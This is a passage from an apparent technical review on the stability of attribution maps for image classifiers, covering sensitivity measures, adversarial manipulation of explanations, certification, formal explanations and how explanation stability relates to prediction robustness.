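Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by comparing how far the map moves with how far the image moves. Their local Lipschitz ratio is the largest value this comparison reaches near x:

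L(x) = maximum over x′ within ε of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the furthest that the map moves within a radius r:

S(x) = maximum over x′ within r of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

The earlier two-pixel network shows how an explanation can change while the label stays the same. The network gives class A the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and class B the score ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose a gradient map explains A's lead over B. At the image (0.51, 0.49), the lead equals 2x₂, so the map is (0, 1), with all the importance on the second pixel. At (0.49, 0.51), B's score is zero and the lead equals x₁ + x₂, so the map is (0.5, 0.5), with equal importance on both pixels. The label is A for both images, and the lead changes only from 0.98 to 1.00.

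The two maps are 0.71 apart and the two images 0.028 apart, which gives a ratio of 25. A change just over half as long is enough to switch off B's unit, and the map jumps by the same amount, so the local Lipschitz ratio is close to 50. The maximum sensitivity is 0.71. An image even closer to the point where the unit switches off would have a higher ratio but the same maximum sensitivity.

Yeh and colleagues note that S(x) can't exceed L(x) times r when both use the same norm and radius r. They prefer S(x) because random sampling gives a stable estimate of it, though sampling can miss the largest change in the explanation.

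Both measures depend on units. If a method's scores are ten times as large, its ratio and its sensitivity are too, even though the map looks the same once drawn. In 2022 Agarwal and colleagues proposed relative stability, which compares percentage changes instead:

maximum over nearby x′ with the same label of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, c)

The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. If a pixel's value rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and its importance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the changes are 2% and 20%, and the ratio for that pixel alone is 10. Other versions replace the change in the image with the change in the network's internal features or in its logits. A weakness is that pixels with almost no importance can dominate the result, since a rise in importance from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 1,000%.

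### Overlap of the most important pixels

People who look at a map mostly notice its brightest parts. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore count how many of the k most important pixels stay among the top k after the change:

overlap = (number of pixels in the top k of both maps) / k

Here are two maps of a nine-pixel image, before and after a small change, with scores that add up to 1.

| Before: left | Before: middle | Before: right | After: left | After: middle | After: right |
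|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | **0.30** | **0.20** | **0.16** | **0.28** | **0.17** |
| 0.04 | **0.15** | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The three highest scores in each map are in bold. Both sets include the centre pixel and the one to its right, but the second set has the pixel left of centre instead of the bottom middle pixel. The overlap is 2 out of 3, or 67%. It would be 100% with k = 2 and 75% with k = 4, so a reported overlap is hard to interpret unless k is also given.

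Two unrelated maps share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k pixels by chance, where n is the number of pixels in each map. That is 33% for the top 3 of 9 pixels, but 2% for the top 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

The measure also does not account for how far the importance has moved. If every bright pixel in the map shifts one place to the left, the overlap can fall steeply even though the map still highlights the same object.

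### Searching for a change that alters the map

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted the search for adversarial examples to explanations. They search for a change to the image, within an ℓ∞ bound, that alters the importance map as much as possible, and accept only images that keep the original label. One version reduces the importance of the top k pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third shifts importance into a region the attacker chooses.

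The search has to follow the slope of the map. In a ReLU network, this slope is zero almost everywhere, because the gradient of a class score is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the border, as in the two-pixel example. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve during the search, and found that the resulting images also changed the original network's maps. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the search changed the maps greatly without changing the predicted labels for all three main methods they tested.

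Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to images of handwritten digits, which barely changed the network's confidence. The explanation maps from LIME and from occlusion, which slides a mask across the image, changed the most. They then searched near each of 100 digits for the worst change in the map. All seven methods were noticeably unstable, especially LIME. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that hide or alter parts of the image are less stable than methods based on gradients.

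The search probably understated the instability of LIME and the related method SHAP, because it had only 40 tries for them, against 200 for the other methods. But the ratio grows with the scale of a method's scores, which makes comparisons between methods less certain.

Gradient maps were also unstable. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly identical image that a ResNet also labelled bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308. The gradient map, however, was completely different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only a few photographs of this size because each search was slow.

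### Ten methods on medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on photographs of skin conditions, scans of the retina and chest X-rays of children. They used four convolutional networks and four transformers, all with accuracies above 90%. Eight of the methods were for the convolutional networks and two were for the transformers.

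For each method, they took 100 images and searched for noise of at most 2/255 that lowered the importance of the top pixels without changing the label. Separately, they applied JPEG compression, lower contrast and speckle noise to all the test images. They compared the maps before and after in three ways:

- **ℓ2 distance** between the maps, where 0 means identical.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, where 1 means identical.
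- **Agreement**, their own measure, which averages each map over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels before comparing where the importance lies. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that highlight entirely separate areas.

Agreement is a lenient measure. Its formula gives about 0.69 when one map is spread evenly over the whole image and the other highlights only the left half.

In the results for a ResNet50 on skin images, how well the explanation holds steady depends on both the explanation method and the kind of change. Each cell lists agreement, then SSIM. Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM are refinements of Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image.

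| Method | Crafted noise, 2/255 | Lower contrast | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| FinerCAM | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.61 |

Grad-CAM and related methods scored well when the contrast was lowered but badly when an attacker chose the noise. Under the attacker's noise, the plain gradient map scored 0.75 for agreement and 0.29 for SSIM, so it highlighted roughly the same areas, although the values of individual pixels changed.

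SmoothGrad's figures are almost the same in every column. This may be because SmoothGrad draws new random noise each time it runs, so two maps of the *same* image would also differ. Comparing two such maps would show how much of the difference comes from the change to the image.

The JPEG column is harder to interpret because compression cut the network's accuracy from 91% to 77%. Some labels therefore changed, and a map for a new label should look different. Lower contrast left accuracy at 90%, so that column is a better test of explanations alone.

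The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ does better than SmoothGrad on agreement and SSIM but worse on ℓ2 distance (25.9 versus 9.6). Grad-CAM++ gives high scores to broad regions, so a modest change probably adds up to a large distance over many pixels.

On the transformers, the AttnLRP method produced the most stable maps under crafted noise. For one transformer on retina scans, its agreement was 0.96 and its SSIM rounded to 1.00. These maps may be very stable, or the search may have failed to find the noise that would change them. On skin images, agreement for the same type of network was 0.87 under crafted noise and 0.59 under JPEG compression, so an everyday change that exceeds the attacker's budget can lower agreement more than small crafted noise does.

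### Certifying individual pixels

A search can't prove that a map is stable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) obtains a proof for each pixel by applying randomized smoothing to the map instead of the label. The method computes a map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image and, in each map, sets the top K% of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. If a statistical test confirms that a pixel gets the same value with a probability above a threshold τ, the method certifies the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise it abstains. The certified radius follows from the two-class formula for smoothed labels, with τ in place of pA. In most of the paper's experiments, the noise level σ is 0.15 and τ is 0.75, so the certified values hold for every ℓ2 change shorter than 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. That is a fifth of the smallest radius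 in the earlier ImageNet results for labels. As with labels, the guarantee covers only the smoothed map.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE, which hides random parts of the image, had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the layers. The other methods that work backwards through the network, including the gradient map, had almost none.

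The gradient map went from one of the worst methods to one of the best when maps were computed at the last layer. But on a ResNet-18, these last-layer gradient maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To test whether the maps were informative, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into one picture and counted how many of the pixels certified as important fell on the correct photograph. The last-layer gradient maps did no better than chance, while RISE, LRP and occlusion were almost perfect when K was 10%.

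### Training networks with steadier maps

How stable an explanation method is can depend on the network. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added random noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared the gradient maps before and after. On adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high as on ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate, however, with a ResNet-50 scoring 56% instead of 76%.

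Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that raising the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights, makes explanations more stable and takes less computation. Large steps can't settle where the loss rises sharply on all sides, so training ends in a flatter region. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that this flatness in the weights also limits how quickly the slopes that make up a gradient map change as the image changes.

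They scale both maps to length 1 and search for the change that turns the map furthest from its original direction, with a penalty for changing the network's output. The score is near 0 if the direction stays the same and can't exceed 2. These are their results for a ResNet50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | Accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
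| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Direct penalty on steep slopes | 84% | 0.11 |
| ReLUs replaced by smooth curves after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of roughly 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The larger learning rate did nearly as well as the direct penalty, and the penalty made training take about four times as long. However, sensitivity varied widely, with a spread of 0.5 around the ordinary network's 0.61. The last row shows that a network can have stable explanations and still classify badly, since its maps never moved but its accuracy on ten classes was no better than guessing.

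The gain was much smaller on a transformer, from 0.11 to 0.07. It often did not appear in maps made from attention weights, the numbers that set how much a transformer draws on each part of the image. A larger learning rate concentrates this attention on fewer parts, and a small change to the image can then move it further. Replacing the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, restored the gain, though the result depended heavily on the replacement. All these experiments were fairly small and used networks trained from scratch. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work.

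### Is the explainer unsteady, or the model?

All these measures treat a changed map as a fault, but a network may process two similar images differently, and an accurate explanation must then change too. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) illustrates this with a decision tree. If two inputs differ only in the feature that the tree tests first, they go down different branches, where the tree applies different rules. Their explanations should therefore differ, however close the inputs are. The two-pixel network behaves in the same way, and both of its maps are correct.

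*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) raises the same problem for counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with a different label. Two neighbouring inputs may be closest to different parts of the decision boundary and so get very different explanations. The stability ratio doesn't show whether the explainer or the boundary is responsible. The paper also points out that an explainer that always gives the same answer, however wrong, would have perfect stability. The last-layer gradient maps nearly do this in practice.

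Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that an unstable network may have unstable explanations, and argue that whether this is a fault should depend on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for bugs wants to see every influence on the prediction, including background noise that matters for one image but not the next. Someone hoping to learn about a disease needs the features that the network uses consistently, so their explanation should be at least as stable as the network.

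A second measure can expose an empty map. Yeh and colleagues pair sensitivity with infidelity, which tests whether the map predicts how the score responds when part of the image changes substantially:

infidelity = average over changes I of (I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Suppose that hiding an object lowers the class score by 3. A map that implies a drop of 2.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while a map of zeros implies no drop and has a squared error of 9. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging a map over nearby images, as SmoothGrad does, lowers its sensitivity, and that moderate averaging can also lower its infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that stability and accuracy are not strictly opposed, because the conflict is between describing the network at one exact image and describing it on average over nearby images.

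Averaging maps over noisy copies of an image can still hide important differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues found that as SmoothGrad averaged more noisy copies, its maps of an ordinary ResNet became more similar to the plain gradient maps of an adversarially trained one, and the similarity was up to 1.4 times as high. A user could wrongly conclude that two quite different networks work alike.

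Their main experiments keep the image and the network fixed and change only the explanation method's settings, so any difference between maps must come from the method. LIME's maps often changed with the random seed, which determines which patches it hides. Occlusion maps depended on the size of the mask. For a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, masks of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because hiding so little of the ball hardly affected the score. Adversarial training made gradient-based maps less sensitive to such settings but did not consistently help LIME. The test takes little compute, and a map that fails it is unreliable regardless of the network.

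### Comparing images with similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the two sources by changing which images count as similar. Two images have to be close in pixels, and the network also has to give the predicted class nearly the same logit for both. Output-similarity robustness is then the average distance between their maps:

OSR(x) = average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ over images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ and |f_ŷ(x′) − f_ŷ(x)| ≤ δ

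A lower value means a more stable explanation. Finding such images involves training a small image generator for each original, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. The two CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently on these two networks. It ranked Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, last on the good network and fourth on the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for all three datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that OSR measures the explanation method and not the quality of the network.

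A constant order of methods across networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because OSR uses the plain distance between maps. A method with small scores would look stable on any network unless the researcher first put all the maps on the same scale. In the generated images shown, the logit can also differ by up to 5, which on some networks is more than the gap between the top two classes.

Similar outputs don't guarantee similar reasons either. In the two-pixel network, A's score is 1.0 for both images, although A's lead depends on one pixel in the first and two in the second. OSR would penalize the explanation method for the change in its map, but would give a map of zeros a perfect score.

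## Whether a stable explanation means a stable prediction

Even if a user gets the same attribution map for two nearly identical images, small changes may still alter the label. Two very simple classifiers prove this, and also that the map can change when the label doesn't.

An image can have a stable explanation and still have an unstable prediction. In the earlier linear classifier with two pixels and a weight difference of (3, 4), the gradient map of the predicted class's lead is (3, 4) for every image with that label. But an image with a lead of 0.01 is only 0.01/5 = 0.002 from the decision boundary in the ℓ2 norm, so a tiny change can flip its label.

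A stable prediction can also have an unstable explanation. Suppose one class always leads the other by 5 + |x₁|, where x₁ is a pixel value shifted so that medium grey is 0. The lead never falls below 5, so every image gets the same label. But the slope of the lead with respect to x₁ is +1 when x₁ is positive and −1 when it is negative. Two images that differ only in x₁, at 0.001 and −0.001, therefore get opposite maps, and the local Lipschitz ratio between them is 2/0.002, or 1,000. An ordinary network can compute |x₁| with just two ReLUs.

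A map that records only the size of each slope would not show this flip, but such maps can also change abruptly, as in the earlier example of a ReLU network with two pixels. Both images in that example were about 0.5 from the decision boundary.

### Maps that add up to the score

The gradient map of a linear classifier doesn't show how close an input is to the decision boundary, because it contains only the weights, not the score. Some explanation methods produce maps whose values add up to the class score, a property called completeness. For these maps, the stability of the explanation is linked to the stability of the prediction.

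Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove it by comparing two maps for each image, one for the predicted class y and one for a rival class y′. If a change to the image makes y′ overtake y, then

½ (‖φ_y(x) − φ_y(x′)‖₁ + ‖φ_y′(x) − φ_y′(x′)‖₁) ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_y′(x))

Suppose the predicted class y has a score of 5 and a rival class y′ has a score of 2. For y′ to overtake y, the fall in y's score and the rise in y′'s score must add up to at least 3. The values in each class's explanation map add up to that class's score, so if the values in the two maps change by less than 3 in total, y′ can't have overtaken y.

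This rule holds for the linear classifier once its map is complete. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives the map (3x₁, 4x₂), whose entries add up to the lead if the classifier has no constant term. The smallest ℓ2 change that closes a lead of 1 lowers the two entries by 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1.

To get a guarantee for an image from the inequality, one must know the largest change in the maps over the whole perturbation set, for every rival class. A search can only underestimate that change. The guarantee is also lost if one rescales the maps or compares only how they rank pixels by importance. If every value in a map shrinks by 90%, the class score also falls by 90%, but the ranking stays the same.

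A test of whether the explanation is stable has to include the map for the rival class. Earlier researchers had created adversarial examples that changed the label but left the map for one class looking nearly the same. Boopathy and colleagues repeated this with a photograph of a monkey that the attack caused to be classified as a "fish". The attack could keep the "monkey" map nearly the same, but the "fish" map still changed a lot. When they measured the change in both maps with the ℓ1 norm, even larger changes to the image barely helped the attack hide it.

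They then trained networks to keep these maps stable, without training them to classify adversarial examples correctly. The table shows results for a small MNIST network and changes of up to 0.2. Map similarity is the rank correlation between the true class's maps before and after an attack on the map. Accuracy is measured under a separate attack on the label.

| Training | Map similarity | Accuracy under attack |
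|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.0% |
| Stable Integrated Gradients maps (earlier method) | 0.66 | 41.0% |
| Stable map for the true class only | 0.75 | 14.0% |
| Stable maps for the true class and its rivals | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.91 | 92.5% |

Networks with more stable explanation maps mostly have more stable labels, but the two rankings don't match exactly. Stabilising only the true class's map gave higher map similarity than the earlier method but much lower accuracy under attack. Each accuracy was measured on 200 images, so only large differences are meaningful.

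On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, training for stable maps gave 27% accuracy under attack, compared with 17% for adversarial training. That 17% is low for adversarial training, since an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 46% in PRBench under the harder AutoAttack. The experiment shows that stabilising maps can make labels more robust, but it is poor evidence that this works better than adversarial training.

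### Smooth networks

If a network's scores change slowly as the image changes, both its labels and its explanations may be stable for that reason. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove this for methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. SHAP, for instance, scores a pixel by comparing the network's output with and without it, averaged over many selections of the other pixels. If an image change of length d moves each output by at most L·d, it moves the difference between two outputs by at most 2L·d. For an image with n pixel values, the whole SHAP map then moves by at most

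2 · √n · L · d

in the ℓ2 norm. Khan and colleagues state the result as a probability, because a network may be smooth around most images but not all. In their experiments on simulated and real data, making networks smoother also made the explanations more stable.

The limit is loose for images. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, it allows the map to move about 111·L times as far as the image does. Smoothness also doesn't guarantee a stable label, because an image whose top two classes are almost tied can still be very close to the decision boundary.

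Gradient maps consist of slopes, so their stability depends on how quickly the slopes change rather than how quickly the lead changes. The lead 5 + |x₁| never changes faster than x₁ does, but its gradient map changes sign at x₁ = 0. A map that measures how much the lead falls when x₁ is removed (set to 0) doesn't change sign, because the lead falls by |x₁|, which is 0.001 for both images.

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, cites research that attributes manipulated maps to irregular decision boundaries in the network rather than to the explanation methods. A smoother boundary should then make both labels and maps more stable. This fits the finding by Bansal and colleagues that adversarially trained networks have far more stable gradient maps under noise. But the argument is about networks, and it doesn't establish that the images with the most stable maps within one network also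 have the most stable labels.

### Clearer maps on robust networks

Robust networks also tend to have gradient maps in which a person can recognise the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a quantity they call alignment, which measures how closely the map resembles the image:

alignment(x) = |x · ∇f_ŷ(x)| / ‖∇f_ŷ(x)‖₂

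For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the ℓ2 input margin. If the weights are (3, 4), the image (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the weights and has an alignment of 1. The image (1, 0) has the same length but an alignment of 0.6. Both images have the same gradient map, so two images with equally stable maps can differ in alignment.

Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times, varying the strength of a penalty on steep slopes. On ImageNet, the networks with larger median margins had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with the margin at first and then levelled off.

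Etmann and colleagues also compared the two quantities image by image within each network. The quantities were highly correlated on MNIST, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation in any of the networks. A bad estimate of the margin probably isn't the reason, because the linear formula they used to estimate it gave results that correlated closely with the distances that a strong search found.

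They attribute this to ImageNet networks being much less linear. A network's score consists of a part that depends on the alignment and a part that comes from the network's constants, and the second part can differ greatly between images. Median alignment can rise across ImageNet networks without a link within any of them. The product x · ∇f_ŷ(x) was positive about as often as negative, so the median rose because the product's values spread further from zero in both directions.

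### Changing the maps without changing the labels

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute the link between stable predictions and stable explanations even when comparing different networks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on stability, and then attacked the networks' explanation maps. The attack takes two images and tries to alter the first so that its map looks like the second's. They count a network's explanations as more robust if the explanation loss, the squared distance between the two maps, is still high when the attack ends. They used 150 images, which gave 22,350 ordered pairs.

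| | Ordinary training | Highest TRADES weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0.00% | 34.87% |
| Explanation loss at the start (×10⁻⁷) | 10.4 | 18.6 |
| Explanation loss at the end (×10⁻⁷) | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| Loss removed by the attack (×10⁻⁷) | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Share of the starting loss removed | 40% | 38% |

Label robustness and final explanation loss rise together, which seems to support a link between stable explanations and stable predictions. Chen and colleagues object that the attack removes more loss from the robust network (7.1, compared with 4.2 from the less robust one), and therefore consider it even more successful there. But the robust network's maps were further apart before the attack. The attack removes about the same share of the starting loss from both networks, 40% from one and 38% from the other. For networks trained with TRADES weights in between, the share is 36%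 or 37%.

These figures therefore don't show whether TRADES made the maps easier or harder to manipulate. The loss, as Chen and colleagues define it, also depends on the scale of the maps, as maximum sensitivity does.

Their more direct test adds a term to adversarial training that depends on how much random noise changes the map. One version penalises these changes and another rewards them. The results below are for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

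| Training | Accuracy under attack | Loss at start → end (×10⁻⁷) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 35.11% | 16.9 → 6.9 | 59% |
| Adversarial, map changes penalised | 35.25% | 3.6 → 1.3 | 64% |
| Adversarial, map changes rewarded | 34.86% | 19.0 → 7.6 | 60% |

The final loss differs sixfold between the last two networks, while accuracy under attack differs by less than half a percentage point. Oddly, the network trained to keep its maps steady under noise has the least robust explanations by this measure. Its maps resemble one another from the start, so the attacker has to change them less. A measure such as maximum sensitivity, which is based on how far a map moves from the original, might well rank these networks in the opposite order.

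The extra term clearly changed the maps but did not change label robustness. Some of the difference in the maps may be scale, since a network can reduce the penalty just by shrinking its slopes. Scale probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the examples that Chen and colleagues show, the penalty spread importance over more pixels and the reward concentrated it on fewer.

The result is less consistent elsewhere. With plain gradient maps and a ResNet18, accuracy under attack was 29% without the extra term, 38% with the penalty and 32% with the reward. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the same network is reported to have 63% accuracy on unaltered images and 74% under attack. A proper search for the worst allowed change can't raise accuracy, so the Fashion-MNIST figures are unreliable.

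More recent work on geometric changes also suggests that predictions can become more stable without more stable explanations. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer so that the regions supporting a prediction stayed on the same parts of the object when the picture was flipped or rotated. Map stability, measured as the overlap of these regions before and after a flip, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Error on ImageNet-P, a benchmark of slightly changing image sequences, fell from 19.5 to 17.4. CGC, an older method, reached the same 17.4 with a map stability of 0.13, no better than the original network's. These error figures are provisional because the paper still contains a drafting note that the ImageNet-P metric needs verification.

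### Comparing images within one network

These training experiments all compare networks. For a single prediction, the question is whether an image with an unusually stable map is also unusually far from the decision boundary. Very few studies address this. The closest is the comparison by Etmann and colleagues, which found no visible relation on ImageNet between how much a map resembles the image and how far the image is from the boundary. It did not test how much the map changes.

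A direct test would resemble the one Ngnawé and colleagues ran for the logit margin. Researchers would measure the input margin of several thousand images, measure how far each map moves when the image changes slightly, and compare the two rankings. The changes would have to be too small to flip any label. Otherwise, images near the boundary would switch class and their maps would explain the new class, so the two measures would agree for a trivial reason. Until someone publishes such a test, a stable map is not good evidence that a particular label is stable.

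### Explanations that must preserve the label

Another approach makes the label part of the definition. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue et al., 2025) treats an explanation as a selection of image patches, with everything else hidden. The selection is stable if revealing more patches doesn't change the network's label. In one example, a network shown only the patches that LIME selects labels the image "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more patches changes the label to "coral reef".

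They define two versions for a selection S and a number of patches r:

- **Hard stability:** revealing any r or fewer additional patches leaves the label the same.
- **Soft stability:** the label stays the same with probability τᵣ when one picks at random from all the ways of revealing up to r more patches.

A selection is hard-stable exactly when τᵣ is 1. Checking this directly quickly becomes impractical as r grows. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select the top 49, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 10,879 ways to reveal up to two of these, about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three and roughly 10¹⁵ ways to reveal up to ten.

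Soft stability needs only a random sample. To estimate τᵣ to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, it is enough to test

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, N is 738, whatever the size of the image or the network. If one wants only to confirm that changes of label are rare, 59 tests are enough. When all 59 keep the label, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it still allows for thousands of additions that change the label.

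An earlier method, MuS, proves hard stability for a smoothed classifier, which averages the network's outputs over images with randomly hidden patches. If the smoothing keeps each patch with probability λ, the method can't prove stability beyond 1/(2λ) added patches. Keeping a quarter of the patches therefore limits the guarantee to at most two added patches, and it makes the classifier noticeably less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing, which keeps at least half of the patches, often improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy.

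On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the patches selected by LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than those selected by gradient-based methods, and all of these methods scored higher than random selection. But LIME was among the least stable methods when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola changed the image and checked how the explanation map changed. Both results can be right, because LIME may select quite different patches for two similar images even if each selection is enough to determine the label.

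Soft and hard stability don't cover small changes to the visible pixels, so a selection of patches can have a perfect score even if a change too small to see would alter the prediction. Both definitions also compare each label with the one that the network gives to the selected patches alone, which may differ from its label for the full photograph. In that case, the selection is a stable explanation of a label that the network didn't give the full photograph.

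### Fixing pixels to secure the label

Formal explanations do concern small changes. They consist of a set of pixels S for which a verifier has proved that

ŷ(x′) = ŷ(x) for every x′ within ε of x that has the same values as x on S

So an attacker can't alter the label by changing the pixels outside S by up to ε each. Some versions are stricter. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the pixels outside S may take any value.

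The set of all pixels trivially satisfies the definition, so researchers look for a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if any pixel is removed. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a lead of 1, this set depends on the budget ε, because changing the first pixel by ε lowers the lead by up to 3ε, and changing the second lowers it by up to 4ε.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | Largest fall in the lead if both pixels change | Minimal explanation |
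|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | no pixels |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | either pixel alone |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | second pixel |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | both pixels |

At a budget of 0.1, the prediction is stable, so the minimal formal explanation is empty. For any classifier, such an explanation contains pixels only if the prediction is fragile at the chosen budget, and keeping those pixels unchanged is then enough to make the prediction stable. At 0.2, two different explanations are equally valid, so a formal explanation need not be unique.

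VeriX, an influential method for finding such sets, goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the label could change if that pixel varied along with those already freed. If it couldn't, the pixel stays free. The order of the pixels affects both the size of the set and the running time, but choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

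It isn't safe to test each pixel separately and free every one that passes, even though this would remove the dependence on testing order. At a budget of 0.2, the linear classifier tolerates changes to either pixel but not to both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this with CROWN's straight-line bounds, which limit how much each pixel can reduce the predicted class's lead. The program can free many pixels at once if their combined reductions still leave that class ahead. It then computes tighter bounds for the remaining pixels and repeats.

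The comparison between FAME and VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, used images of digits with a budget of 0.05 and German traffic signs with a budget of 0.01. The averages cover only images whose predictions were not already robust.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s |
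| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s |

For the convolutional digit network, fixing an average of 122 of the 784 pixels guarantees that the label stays the same when each of the others changes by up to about 13 steps out of 255. FAME's sets of fixed pixels always guarantee the label, but they may include pixels that an exact verifier would allow to change. A final run of VeriX+ on this network reduced the average to 114 pixels and raised the time to 34 seconds.

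These networks and images are small. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition, and believe they produced the first formal explanations for an architecture this complex. ResNet-2B is still much simpler than a classifier for full-size photographs.

The guarantee also depends on which wrong labels the proof rules out. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) looks for pixels that prevent a switch to one chosen class. For a sign showing a speed limit of 50, it found such a set for the class "end of speed limit 80". With those pixels fixed, small changes to the rest of the image could still change the prediction to a speed limit of 60.

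## Whether robust predictions are more often correct

A stable prediction can still be wrong, because the input margin depends only on where the predicted label changes. If a developer swaps the names "cat" and "dog" in a network's list of labels, every image keeps the same margin, but nearly all the network's correct answers for cats and dogs become wrong.

Ngnawé and colleagues warn that a score for finding fragile predictions can't identify errors, because a fragile image may lie on the correct or the wrong side of the decision boundary. For example, an image just inside the "cat" region may show a cat or a dog.

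However, training ties the labels to the images, so among one trained network's predictions, those with larger margins might be right more often.

### Accuracy and confidence in ten groups of images

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether robust predictions are more often correct. They used three ordinarily trained networks, with accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet. For each test image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that changed the network's predicted label, then divided the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On all three datasets, accuracy increased with robustness.

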